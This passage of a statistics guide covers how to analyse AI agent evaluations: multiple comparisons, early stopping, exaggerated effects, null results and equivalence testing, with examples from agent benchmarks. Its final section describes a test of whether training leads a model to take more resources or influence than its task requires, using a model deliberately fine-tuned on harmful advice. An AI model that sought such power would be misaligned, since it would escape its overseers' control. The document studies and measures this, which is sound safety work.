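The easiest remedy is to choose one primary outcome before running anything and test it at the full 5% level. Krishnamachari advises picking the measure most closely tied to the main claim, then reporting a few secondary measures whether or not they favor the method. A dated plan, or preregistration, shows readers that the team made this choice before it saw the results.

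A team with several important outcomes can rank them in advance and test them in that order, each at 5%, stopping at the first that isn't significant. The family-wise error rate stays at 5% because a false positive can occur only if the first comparison with no real effect comes out significant. Graphical testing is more flexible. Each hypothesis starts with a share of the 5%, which is passed on to other hypotheses if its result is significant. *AnyRank* (2026), a method for ranking robot control policies, uses graphical testing to gain power when comparing several policies.

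A team can test the pooled effect before testing effects within categories of tasks. If the 50 tasks fall into ten categories of five, the MDE with ten rollouts per task is 8.9 points for the whole suite but at least 28 for one category, or 36 after a Bonferroni correction. The MDE is about 18 points even for comparing the effects in two halves of the suite, such as 25 coding tasks and 25 browser tasks.

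A pooled test can miss an intervention that helps in some categories and harms in others. An analysis of variance, which tests for any difference among several groups, can detect this. A significant result from either test only justifies going on to test individual categories. One category with a large real effect may make the overall result significant, so the comparisons in the other nine still need correction.

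**A hierarchical model** estimates all the effects together and pulls each one towards their average m. If the true effects have a standard deviation of s and each estimate has an independent standard error of SE, the adjusted estimate is:

m + s²/(s² + SE²) × (estimate − m)

Suppose several prompts have an average effect of 2 points, their true effects have a standard deviation of 3 points, and each estimate has a standard error of 3.2 points. The multiplier on each estimate's distance from the average is then 0.47, so an estimated gain of 10 points shrinks to 5.8. The most extreme estimates, which tend to contain the most chance error, move the furthest.

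Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested this kind of shrinkage on systems in which a language model rewrites its own instructions. The model writes four new versions at a time, and the system keeps the best one if it beats the current version on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the winners' average advantage over the other versions was 5.0 points too high. Shrinkage brought it within 0.6 points of the value on other questions. But estimates of the multiplier from a single run were imprecise. When a few rewrites failed badly, the usual assumption that effects are normally distributed also made the measurements look more reliable than they were.

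### Exploratory work and open reporting

Some researchers argue that exploratory work needs no correction. Following up a false lead takes one more experiment, while a correction can hide an effect that nobody looks for again. The size of the family of comparisons is also arbitrary, since nobody can say whether this week's ten prompts belong with last month's twenty.

These are good reasons not to correct for multiple comparisons when deciding what to test next, but they don't justify presenting an exploratory result as an established finding. In exploratory runs with three seeds per setting, Hu and Tang saw their self-improving systems get worse when the proposed changes contained no real improvements. The decline did not recur in the preregistered study that followed.

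Correcting for multiple comparisons also can't account for analysis choices left out of the count. If a team picks its metric, cut-off or subset of tasks after seeing the data, the effective number of tests is far larger than the number it reports. Krishnamachari recommends fixing the analysis in advance and reporting every configuration, including the unfavourable ones.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) report their comparisons openly in *CatchBench*, a benchmark for tools that detect failures in agent runs. They publish 138 comparisons, each with its own 95% interval, and state that they applied no correction. They also identify one group of comparisons that they fixed before scoring, and a matching group that they assembled after seeing the scores and therefore call exploratory.

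On average, about seven of 138 such intervals will miss the true value. Because the whole list is public, readers can correct for this. A Bonferroni correction for 138 comparisons makes a normal interval about 1.8 times as wide. For example, a language model judge scored 0.048 higher than a rule-based scanner at finding unnecessary permissions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The interval for that difference, 0.021 to 0.074, would widen to roughly 0 to 0.10.

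CatchBench also shows how much one analytical choice can matter. Zhao and colleagues tested whether information about the dependencies between an agent's steps helps to predict failure after adjusting for run length. On one set of coding runs, this information raised the probability of ranking a failed run above a successful one by 0.147 with a linear adjustment, but changed it by −0.005 with a more flexible one. A team that tried both and published only the first would appear to have found a large effect in a single test.

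### Checking results as they arrive

Testing repeatedly as rollouts come in, and stopping as soon as the difference is significant, produces more false positives than testing once at the end with the same threshold. The estimated difference fluctuates by chance as data accumulate, so each check is another chance for it to be beyond the threshold even if the intervention has no effect.

Lakens reports in *Sequential Analysis* that the false positive rate rises from 5% to 14% after five equally spaced checks, 37% after 100 and 53% after 1,000. In *AV-AIVAT*, Li, Chen and Huang (2026) simulated a leaderboard for poker-playing agents whose evaluators watched an ordinary confidence interval and stopped at the first favourable moment. In this simulation, 61% of the agents with no real advantage appeared to have one.

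**Group-sequential methods** fix this by planning the checks, or looks, and applying a stricter threshold at each. Pocock's version uses the same threshold at every look, which is 2.9% for two looks, 2.2% for three and about 1.1% for ten. McPherson calculated the figure for ten in 1974, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. O'Brien and Fleming's version makes early stopping very difficult and leaves the final threshold almost unchanged. With three looks, a result must be at least 3.47 standard errors from zero to be significant at the first, 2.45 at the second and 2.00 at the third.

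To keep 90% power, a Pocock design with two looks at the data needs up to 10% more data than a single test. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* calculates that a three-look design needs up to 15% more. On average, the three-look design uses only 72% of the single-test sample if the effect is as large as planned, and 114% if there is no effect. An O'Brien–Fleming design with five looks raises the maximum sample by only about 3%, from 190 to 196 people per group in an example from *Lecture 7 Intro Clinical Trials*.

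A team can also change the number and timing of looks during the experiment if it uses an alpha-spending function, which sets how much of the 5% false-positive rate may have been used by each stage. The team then recalculates the thresholds at each look. However, the decision to take an extra look must not depend on the results so far. A team that also tests several interventions must correct for both the tests and the looks.

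If the team plans to look at results early, an agentic suite's tasks must run in random order, because the first third of an alphabetical list may come from one project. If each look follows another round of reruns, the team should measure progress by information (one divided by the variance of the estimated effect) instead of by the number of rollouts. In the 50-task example, the first five of ten rounds provide 60% of the information about new tasks. A small suite may also have too few results for an early look. A third of the way through a single run of 50 tasks, about six pairs will be discordant, but McNemar's exact test requires at least seven, all in one direction, to meet the 2.2% threshold.

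Early stopping can save more on larger benchmarks. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, applied Pocock's method to 206 models that answer questions about images, checking results in batches of 100. Stopping once a model's score was known to within 2.5 points saved 80% of the cost. They also suggest stopping for futility, when a useful difference has become unlikely. Stopping for futility can't create false positives, but it can miss a real effect when early results are unfavorable.

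**Anytime-valid methods** let a team check its results as often as it likes and stop for any reason. They replace the usual confidence interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes a simple version and a more efficient one. The simple version divides the 5% error among all possible sample sizes and ignores the data's variance. For one agent's pass rate on 50 tasks, it gives a margin of ±35 percentage points, compared with ±14 for an ordinary interval at a pass rate of 50%.

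The more efficient version uses imaginary bets. For each candidate value of the average, a gambler starts with $1 and bets against that value at odds that would be fair if it were correct. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so the method discards any value whose gambler reaches $20. In Asiaee's experiments on explanations of neural networks, this version needed 10 to 30 times fewer observations than the simple one.

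Even efficient methods require much more data. For a leaderboard comparison with about 12,000 questions, Kotawala found that an anytime-valid test needs 2.15 times as much data as a single test. The same factor would raise the MDE of the 50-task example with ten rollouts from 8.9 points to 13.

*Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) offers a more efficient method for experiments with a planned maximum size. At each step, the researcher calculates the probability, given the data so far, that the planned final test will be significant if the remaining data show no true effect. The researcher stops early if this probability is high enough. When there is no effect, the probability starts at 5% and does not rise on average, so it can reach 90% in at most 5/0.9, or 5.6%, of experiments. A slightly stricter final test lowers this limit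 to 5%.

### Why significant effects tend to be too large

When power is low, only an unusually large estimate can be significant. In the 50-task example with one rollout per task and arm, an estimate must reach 16.4 points to be significant. If an intervention truly adds 5 points, any significant estimate is therefore at least three times the true effect.

*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) proposed calculating two consequences of this filter. The exaggeration ratio, or Type M (magnitude) error, is the average size of significant estimates divided by the true effect. The Type S (sign) error rate is the share of significant estimates that point in the wrong direction. The table gives both for a true effect of 5 points on the 50 tasks.

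| Rollouts per task and arm | Power | Smallest significant estimate | Average significant estimate | Wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 16.4 points | 20.2 points | 6% |
| 5 | 23% | 8.0 points | 10.4 points | 0.3% |
| 10 | 35% | 6.2 points | 8.3 points | 0.1% |
| Unlimited | 78% | 3.6 points | 5.7 points | almost none |

With one rollout, the average significant estimate is four times the true effect, and about one significant result in 17 makes a helpful intervention look harmful. Exaggeration becomes a serious problem below about 50% power, and wrong signs below about 10%. At 80% power, the average significant estimate is only 1.12 times the true effect.

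Gelman and Carlin's main example is a study of 2,972 people that found attractive parents 8 percentage points more likely to have a daughter (p = 0.015). Known influences on the sex ratio mostly change it by less than 2 points, and Gelman and Carlin expected any true difference to be well under 1. Even if the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from this design would be eight times too large on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

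The calculation needs a plausible true effect from outside the study, because the study's own significant estimate is in doubt. For agents, one source is the effects of similar interventions measured on large suites. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, notes that Gelman has since said he would not use the method in practice and values it mainly as rhetoric. The exaggeration follows from the significance threshold, whether or not anyone calculates it. A team can avoid it by reporting every estimate with its interval, significant or not.

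### Choosing the best of several variants

Picking the highest score exaggerates effects, as a significance filter does. Suppose ten prompts each help on some tasks and hurt on others, with no average effect. The best of the ten will appear to beat a shared baseline by an average of 9 points after one rollout on each of the 50 tasks, and by 3.4 points after ten rollouts per task.

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) measured this overstatement in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*. A program rewrote the prompts of an agent that writes reports with citations, and they kept whichever of seven versions scored best on 24 tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, that version beat the original by 0.202 on those tasks and by 0.079 on 500 tasks about other topics. In two repeats of the whole process, the gain also fell on the new tasks, from 0.290 to 0.130 and from 0.147 to 0.112.

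Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to selection from a small sample with a noisy judge, not to memorization. Nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of memorized answers to the 24 separate questions used to write it, but the prompt gained only 0.090 even on those questions.

Repeated selection on the same tasks makes the problem worse. In Hu and Tang's preregistered study, the final instructions scored higher on the questions used to select them than on 600 others. The gap was 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions and 1 to 5 points with 256. Stricter rules for accepting a change, including significance tests, did not improve final accuracy over whole runs.

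Choosing the highest-scoring candidate can still be sensible when the candidates cost the same, even if its lead is not significant. But the team can't trust the size of the gain, and it may not be sure which candidate is best. *CIPHER* (2026) compared 48 configurations of a data science agent, and the best one came first in only 57.7% of bootstrap resamples. Five others were statistically indistinguishable from it, so a team could reasonably choose the cheapest of the six.

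To measure the gain, the team has to run the winner and the baseline again. New rollouts on the same tasks remove the overstatement caused by luck in the first rollouts, but the winner may also have scored highest partly because those tasks happened to suit it. With ten useless prompts and ten rollouts per task, new rollouts on the same 50 tasks would cut the average overstatement from 3.4 points to 1.1, and removing the remaining 1.1 points would require new tasks.

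A team with only 50 tasks can choose a prompt on 25 of them and confirm its effect on the other 25. Suppose one of ten prompts truly adds 10 points and the others add nothing. Running all ten prompts and a baseline ten times each on every task takes 5,500 rollouts, and with a Bonferroni correction the test detects the good prompt about 64% of the time. The team could instead use half of those rollouts to choose a winner on 25 tasks, and the other half to run the winner and the baseline 55 times each on the remaining 25. The confirmation is a single test, so it needs no correction. With this design, the team picks the good prompt and confirms it about 84% of the time, but can establish only one winner.

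Confirmation tasks give an unbiased estimate only if they play no part in choosing the intervention. In Hu and Tang's study, comparing the starting and current instructions on 64 previously unused questions removed the bias on average, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. A team that revises its prompt after a disappointing confirmation result needs new tasks for the next confirmation.

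## What a non-significant result shows

An agent that passes 28 of 50 tasks with a new prompt and 25 with its old one has not improved significantly. Many researchers would go on to conclude that the new prompt has no effect. Their argument has three steps:

1. If the prompt had an effect, the test would have given a significant result.
2. The test did not give a significant result.
3. Therefore, the prompt has no effect.

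The argument is valid and its second premise is true, but its first premise holds only for effects large enough for the design to detect. In the 50-task example, a single run detects a 30-point gain about 95% of the time but misses a 5-point gain about 91% of the time. A non-significant result is therefore strong evidence against a 30-point gain but almost no evidence against a 5-point one.

Altman and Bland warned medical researchers in 1995 that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence." Tanboga's *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes a 1978 review in which Freiman and colleagues found that only 6% of 71 "negative" trials had at least 90% power to detect a 25% improvement. Researchers still often ignore this warning. In a 2019 survey that Tanboga cites, more than half of the trials with non-significant results reported "no difference" or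 "no benefit" in their abstracts.

### How far a null result shifts the odds

Taken literally, Altman and Bland's slogan goes slightly too far, because a null result always provides some evidence against an effect that the test could have detected. Bayes' rule gives the amount. Suppose a team starts with even odds that a prompt adds either nothing or 5 points. A non-significant result has a 95% probability if the prompt does nothing, and a probability of 1 − power if it adds 5 points. The chance that the prompt works, given a null result, is therefore:

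(1 − power) / ((1 − power) + 0.95)

At 9% power, the chance of an effect after a non-significant result is 0.91/1.86, or 49%, so the team is almost as uncertain as it was before running 100 rollouts. Ten rollouts per task raise the power to 35%, and a non-significant result then lowers the chance of an effect to 41%. At 80% power, it lowers the chance to 17%.

Even the 17% is an average over quite different outcomes, because a non-significant difference can be zero or several points. A design with 80% power to detect 5 points has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If the observed difference is exactly zero, the chance that the prompt adds 5 points falls to 2%. An observed gain of 3 points is also non-significant, but it raises the chance to 69%, because 3 is closer to 5 than to 0.

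### Two costly readings

A team that develops a safeguard usually tests it on ordinary tasks, to see whether it hinders the agent, and on risky scenarios, to see whether it prevents harm. A null result from either test is easy to misread.

A non-significant result on the ordinary tasks does not show that the safeguard leaves capability intact. If the safeguard actually lowers the success rate from 50% to 45%, a single run of 50 tasks will usually show no significant loss, and the team will deploy a safeguard that makes the agent complete a tenth fewer tasks. Smaller suites are more likely to miss such a loss, so a developer who wants a safeguard to look harmless has an incentive to test it on too few tasks. *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) raises the same problem in product safety and environmental protection, where missing a real harm may be a more serious error than a false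 alarm. Some scientists in those fields want to reverse the burden of proof, so that whoever says a product is harmless has to show it.

*Next steps after airing disagreement on a scientific issue with policy implications* describes one example, a dispute about wild salmon. Researchers tested three hypotheses about the burden that fighting off viruses places on the fish, and rejected all three because the results were not significant. The question mattered for policy because one of the viruses may threaten wild populations.

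It is a mistake to conclude from a non-significant result on the risky scenarios that the safeguard does not work. When the harm is rare, even a perfect safeguard seldom gives a significant result on a small suite, so a team that drops every safeguard that lacks a significant result will drop many good ones. Such a team would have dropped the privacy prompt that Goel and Gurevych tried on Claude Opus 4.7, although the prompt prevented about half the leaks in their sample.

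A noisy design can miss a sizeable effect. Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, studied a system in which one model writes tests for a program and a second, the critic, adds tests for the planted bugs that the first set missed. The first experiment found no significant advantage for a critic from a different developer. But each arm generated its own initial tests, and on one program, initial tests caught anywhere from 50 to 168 bugs, depending on the attempt. In a second experiment, both critics started from the same initial tests, and the critic from the other developer caught 18 percentage points more of the remaining bugs, with an interval from 4 to 35. A single replicate accounted for much of that gap, so its size is doubtful, but the earlier null result had not shown that the critics were equally good.

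### Two exact ties

*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) tested a remedy for tool results that look normal but are wrong, such as a negative price. A program checks each result against rules learned from normal runs or taken from public data. When a result breaks a rule, the program attaches a note that describes the problem and lists other tools the agent could try. On tasks with planted faults, this raised the average completion rate of four models from 10.9% to 28.1%.

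Two of their other comparisons ended in ties. On workflows with no planted faults, agents completed 74 of 114 both with and without the monitor. On a set of retail tasks where an order's payment did not match its item total, one model completed 35 of 50 in both arms. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 1.0 for both comparisons.

Both comparisons ended in a tie, but the fault-free one gives a much more precise estimate of the monitor's effect. In that comparison, the monitor turned five failures into successes and five successes into failures, and the 95% interval for its effect runs from −5.3 to +5.3 points, which rules out a large loss. In the retail comparison, nine of only 50 tasks changed in each direction. The interval there is about ±17 points, so the monitor could be doing a great deal of good or harm.

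Panthi and Abdelfattah also varied the contents of the note. Restoring the list of alternative tools to a note without it added 11.4 points (p = 0.028). Adding details about the fault, or showing the note later, made no detectable difference. These comparisons had a minimum detectable effect (MDE) of about 18 points, and the paper describes them as "bounding rather than establishing equivalence". That caution is justified because an experiment with this MDE would detect an effect as large as that of the tool list only about 40% of the time. Details about the fault could therefore matter nearly as much as the list and still go undetected.

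### Significant on one suite but not on another

The article *Interaction effect* explains that a significant difference in one group and a non-significant one in another do not show that the second group has no effect. Researchers often make this mistake when they conclude that an intervention works on one kind of task and not on another because only one of the results is significant. If an intervention has the same effect on two suites and each test has 80% power, one result will be significant and the other not in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%, of experiments. At 50% power, this happens half the time.

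The researcher should instead test the difference between the two effects, combining their standard errors as for two independent arms. The retail tasks in *Outcome Monitors* show why. Two models each attempted the same 50 tasks with each of two faults, either an impossible order status or a payment that did not match the item total. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's counts and treat the results for the two faults as independent.

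| Model | Gain with status faults | Gain with payment faults | Difference between gains | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +28 (p = 0.0001) | 0 (p = 1.0) | 28 points | 0.008 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +18 (p = 0.004) | +6 (p = 0.61) | 12 points | 0.20 |

Both models have one significant gain and one non-significant gain. The data show that the monitor helps Flash more with one fault than with the other, but the 12-point difference for Pro could easily be due to chance.

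### When the intervention never took hold

Even a precise null result can leave the researcher's question open if the agents did not respond to the intervention as the researcher assumed. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, ran 1,772 small prediction markets in which language models traded on private information. Economic theory predicts that prices will reach the right value whether traders consider only the current round or plan ahead. In the experiment, prompts telling the models to plan ahead had no significant effect on accuracy.

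Galanis considers two explanations for the null result. The models may have planned ahead without affecting prices, as the theory predicts, or they may have been unable to plan. Their messages suggest that they could not plan. In markets with nine rounds, they became more honest about their private information in rounds 3 and 6, as if trading were about to end, and then went back to hiding it. The result is therefore weak evidence about markets in which traders do plan ahead.

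An average can also hide an effect. In Galanis's markets, the starting price had no detectable effect overall, but it did matter in the hardest ones.

### When two rates are "about the same"

Developers describe how they tested a new model in a document called a system card. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A claim that two models misbehave about equally often needs the same caution. Suppose an old model misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 independent rollouts and a new one in 12. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.7 percentage points to a rise of 1.1, so the new model might misbehave twice as often as the old one. Readers can judge such a claim only if the card gives the interval, the number of separate scenarios tested, and the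 largest difference the developer would still call "about the same".

The same problem arises in trials with people. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to complete tasks that model the steps for making a virus. Four of the 77 participants with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

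The models might therefore have cut the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The trial is more informative in absolute terms. So few people succeeded in either arm that it rules out a rise of more than about 7 percentage points. Whether this supports the paper's conclusion that the models "did not substantially increase" completion depends on whether the relative or the absolute change matters. Hong and colleagues also looked for partial progress. For 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, more participants reached the step with language models than without. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

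### Why observed power adds nothing

When a result is not significant, reviewers sometimes ask for the study's power, and the researcher calculates it by assuming that the true effect equals the observed one. Hoenig and Heisey show that this "observed power" is only the p-value in another form. For a simple two-sided test at the 5% level, p-values of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.05 always correspond to observed power of about 10%, 25% and 50%, whatever the number of tasks. Observed power is therefore always low when a result is not significant, so it cannot show that a null result came from a test with high power.

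Using observed power to weigh the evidence leads to the wrong conclusion. Suppose two experiments each find that a prompt gives a gain of 6 points, with standard errors of 4 and 10. Neither result is significant, but the first is better evidence that the prompt works, because its p-value is 0.13, compared with 0.55 for the second. The first also has higher observed power, at 32% compared with 9%. If high observed power made a null result more convincing, the first experiment would therefore be the better evidence that the prompt does nothing. Hoenig and Heisey call this the power approach paradox.

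*The Use of "Post-Hoc Power" Calculations* (Replication Index, 2026) notes that the criticism does not apply to every power calculation made after the data are in. A team can calculate the power to detect a 5-point effect at any time, if it chose 5 points for reasons unrelated to the result. This figure describes the design and helps show whether the experiment could have answered the question.

A power calculation does not show which effects the data have ruled out. Panthi and Abdelfattah describe their retail tie as consistent with any effect below the minimum detectable effect of about 23 points, but the confidence interval already excludes effects above 17 points. A test can also have high power to detect an effect that the data then fail to exclude. In an example from Hoenig and Heisey, an experiment gives an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 1.03, which is just short of significance.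 The test had 97% power to detect a true effect of 4, yet the 95% interval extends to 4.01, so the data do not exclude that effect.

A report of a null result should therefore give the MDE, or the power for an effect fixed in advance, to describe the design, and the interval to describe the finding. Tanboga sorts non-significant results by comparing the interval with the smallest difference that would matter. If that is 5 points, the variances of the 50-task example could give these results:

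| Design | Estimate | 95% interval | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, one rollout each | +2 | −14 to +18 | Inconclusive: a large gain or a large loss is possible |
| 50 tasks, ten rollouts each | −3 | −9 to +3 | No gain of 5 points, but possibly a loss of more than 5 |
| 172 tasks, ten rollouts each | +0.5 | −3 to +4 | No gain or loss of 5 points |

### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test turns the last row of the table into a formal conclusion. An ordinary test starts by assuming that there is no difference and asks whether the data contradict this. An equivalence test starts by assuming that there is a difference large enough to matter. The most common version, which Schuirmann described in 1987, consists of two one-sided tests (TOST):

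1. Before the experiment, choose the equivalence margin m, the largest difference that would not matter in practice.
2. Run the paired comparison and calculate the estimated difference d and its standard error, SE.
3. Test whether the intervention lowers the success rate by m or more. Reject this if (d + m)/SE is above 1.645.
4. Test whether it raises the success rate by m or more. Reject this if (m − d)/SE is above 1.645.
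5. If the data reject both, conclude that the true difference lies between −m and +m.

Each test has a 5% significance level, with no correction for running two, because the procedure requires both to succeed. The true difference cannot be both below −m and above +m, so at most one of the tests can give a false positive. The procedure gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the estimate, lies entirely between −m and +m.

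With ten rollouts per task in the 50-task example, the standard error is 3.2 points. Even if the observed difference were zero, the 90% interval would run from −5.2 to +5.2, so this design has almost no chance of showing equivalence within 5 points.

If the true difference is zero, the number of tasks for 80% power is:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (variance of one task's difference) / m²

The second number is 1.282 instead of the usual 0.84 because the test can fail at either the upper or the lower margin, so keeping the total failure rate at 20% means allowing only 10% at each. With a variance of 0.05 and a margin of 5 points, this gives 8.56 × 0.05/0.0025, or 172 tasks. Detecting a 5-point difference with the same number of rollouts takes 157 tasks.

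### Testing for non-inferiority

A team testing a safeguard for side effects rarely minds if the agent's success rate goes up. It can drop the fourth step and run a non-inferiority test, which checks only whether the loss is smaller than m. The test can now fail on one side only, so 0.84 replaces 1.282 in the formula and the required number of tasks falls to 124. A stricter one-sided significance level of 2.5% raises it to 157.

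The table gives the requirements for a 5-point margin and the smallest margins that 50 tasks can establish with 80% power. All figures assume a true difference of zero.

| Rollouts per task and arm | Tasks, non-inferiority | Tasks, equivalence | Smallest margin with 50 tasks, non-inferiority | Smallest margin with 50 tasks, equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 866 | 1,199 | 20.8 points | 24.5 points |
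| 5 | 207 | 286 | 10.1 points | 11.9 points |
| 10 | 124 | 172 | 7.9 points | 9.3 points |
| Unlimited | 42 | 58 | 4.5 points | 5.3 points |

If the safeguard's true effect is a loss of 2 points, that loss is only 3 points from the margin, so showing non-inferiority with ten rollouts takes 344 tasks instead of 124. If the safeguard instead adds 2 points, 64 tasks are enough.

A result can be both significant and equivalent. If a large experiment finds a loss of 2 points with a standard error of 0.5, the loss is almost certainly real and smaller than an equivalence margin of 5 points. A team that declared equivalence only when a high-powered test was non-significant would not declare it here, because the estimate is precise enough to make the loss significant. Hoenig and Heisey object that this rule requires a smaller observed difference as the experiment becomes more precise, when better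 data should make equivalence easier to show.

### Making sure the test could have failed

Careless work mostly hides real effects in an ordinary significance test, but in an equivalence test it can lead to a false conclusion that the two arms are equivalent. A real loss looks smaller when the judge makes random mistakes, when the suite includes tasks that both arms always pass, or when somebody forgot to switch on a safeguard.

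A positive control guards against these failures. The team adds an arm with a change known to matter, such as a weaker model or a missing tool, and checks that the suite detects it. If the suite cannot distinguish the agent from a clearly worse one, finding no difference with and without the safeguard is very weak evidence that the safeguard has no effect.

When two arms give identical results on every task, the normal interval for the difference between them has zero width and would appear to prove equivalence at any margin, so the Bonett–Price interval is safer.

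### Choosing the margin

The margin should come from the decision that depends on the result. Suppose a safeguard prevents 20 leaks in every 1,000 tasks, and the team would give up two completed tasks to avoid one leak. The team would accept a loss of up to 40 completed tasks per 1,000, so the margin is 4 percentage points. Someone with different priorities would choose a different margin, which is one reason to publish the reasoning with the number.

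How much a change of a few points matters depends on the starting rate. A 5-point loss takes an agent from a 50% success rate to 45%, but it doubles the failures of an agent that succeeds 95% of the time. For rare harms, a 2-point margin would allow a 1% leak rate to triple.

Halving the equivalence margin quadruples the number of tasks needed. With ten rollouts per task, showing equivalence within 5 points takes 172 tasks, and within 2.5 points takes 686. This gives teams a reason to choose a wide margin, especially after they have seen the result, because almost any null result is equivalent within some margin. Teams therefore need to fix the margin in advance.

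Updates that each pass a non-inferiority test can still add up to an unacceptable loss. If each of five updates lowers the success rate by 4 points and passes a test against the previous version with a 5-point margin, the agent's success rate ends up 20 points below where it started. Comparing every update with the original version prevents this.

When no margin is obvious, a researcher can report the smallest one that the data would support and let readers decide whether it is small enough. Zhang and Yang (2026) do this in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, a study of how scores change when a new version of a language model judge replaces an old one. They tested whether giving both versions the same background facts would bring their scores closer together. The facts narrowed the gap by 0.060 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.039 to 0.158, which is not significant. They also report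 that the data exclude effects of 0.143 or more, the upper end of the 90% interval, so readers know how large an effect the study could have missed.

### The Bayesian alternative

An equivalence test controls how often a team will wrongly declare two arms equivalent, but it does not give the probability that they are equivalent. A Bayesian analysis gives that probability if the researcher first specifies a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each effect was before the experiment.

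Suppose ten rollouts on each of the 50 tasks give an estimated gain of 1 point, with a standard error of 3.2. One researcher expects interventions of this kind to have effects centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. Before the experiment, this researcher puts the probability of an effect within 5 points of zero at 38%, and the data raise it to 89%. A colleague who expects a standard deviation of 3 points starts at 90% and ends at 98%, so most of the colleague's confidence came from the prior.

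Tanboga therefore recommends repeating the analysis with at least three priors: a sceptical one centred on no effect, an optimistic one and a pessimistic one. If all of them lead to the same conclusion, that conclusion comes from the data rather than the choice of prior. When results exist for similar interventions on large suites, a prior based on those effects would be more persuasive than any of these.

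Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, distinguishes methods that test for the absence of a *meaningful* effect, such as equivalence tests and intervals, from those that test for the absence of *any* effect. The latter include Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predicted the data. For the same 1-point gain, a Bayes factor comparing an effect of exactly zero with effects that have a standard deviation of 5 points favours zero by only 1.8 to 1. With one rollout per task, the ratio would be 1.2 to 1. A small suite gives little support to either hypothesis, and the Bayes factor shows this directly, whereas "p = 0.75" is easy to mistake for strong evidence of no effect.

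### Published claims that two models are equivalent

Compressing a model, usually by storing its weights at lower precision, makes it cheaper to run. Developers commonly announce compressed models with phrases such as "negligible degradation". Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 such claims in research papers, model descriptions and software documentation. None gave an equivalence margin in advance. Ten used only words, and six gave a number measured afterwards, such as the percentage of the original score that the compressed model kept. None came with per-question results for the tasks behind the claim, so readers could not run a paired test. Singh does not say any of the claims are false, and the sample is too small and selective to represent the field.

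Singh also collected 1,707 published comparisons with results for each question. Typically, the two models' scores differed by 2.2 points, but one model was right and the other wrong on 12% of the questions. Most of these disagreements cancelled out in the average. The scores were exactly equal in 145 comparisons, and in 128 of those the models still got different questions right. Two agents with equivalent pass rates may likewise fail at different tasks, which matters to a user who relies on one of those tasks.

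Most of the comparisons were inconclusive, showing neither equivalence within 2 points nor a significant difference from the original model. This was true of 69% of comparisons for older compressed models and 78% for newer ones. The older models were equivalent to the original in 4.9% of comparisons and significantly different in 26.5%. For the newer models, the shares were 17.2% and 6.1%.

The audit tabulates how many questions an equivalence claim needs, which depends on how often the models disagree, not on how hard the questions are. For a margin of 2 points, Singh gives 2,164 questions for MMLU, where typical disagreement is 14%, and 749 for the harder GPQA, where it is 4.8%. Both figures are too low for the stated 80% power because Singh's formula uses a z-value of 0.84 where an equivalence test needs 1.282. The true power is 60% when the models are equally good. Correcting this raises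 the requirements by 39%, to about 3,000 questions for MMLU and 1,040 for GPQA.

Singh reports that an early version of the analysis set each source's margin after the fact, using the largest difference that source had reported. This raised the number of claims with too few questions from one to five. Singh later withdrew these margins because they were measured results, not tolerances that anyone had chosen, and went back to the 2-point margin registered at the start.

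### A calibrated test for changes in a model's disposition

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, combines several of these methods to test whether further training makes a model less safe. In the main set of questions, Kaplan presents 30 situations, each worded six ways, and asks whether the model would take more resources or influence than its task requires. Another model classifies the answers. Because the six wordings of each situation are closely related, Kaplan treats the 30 situations as the independent units.

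To compare baseline against baseline, Kaplan had each of 40 model versions answer everything twice. The 95% interval for the difference between the two runs excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. As a positive control, Kaplan trained a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 pieces of medical advice, all subtly harmful. Its share of acceptable answers was 12 points lower than that of the same model trained on correct advice.

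Kaplan then varied the proportion of harmful advice. When three-quarters of the advice was harmful, the share of acceptable answers fell by 1.2 points, which was not significant. The minimum detectable effect was 3.2 points, and the 90% interval lay within 3 points of zero. Kaplan had not set an equivalence margin beforehand, so the interval gives readers a bound to interpret, not a passed equivalence test. The interval also does not account for differences between servers, which were as large as about 3 points. For some other comparisons, Kaplan reports that 30 situations were too few to rule out a 5-point change, and says only that the test detected no effect.

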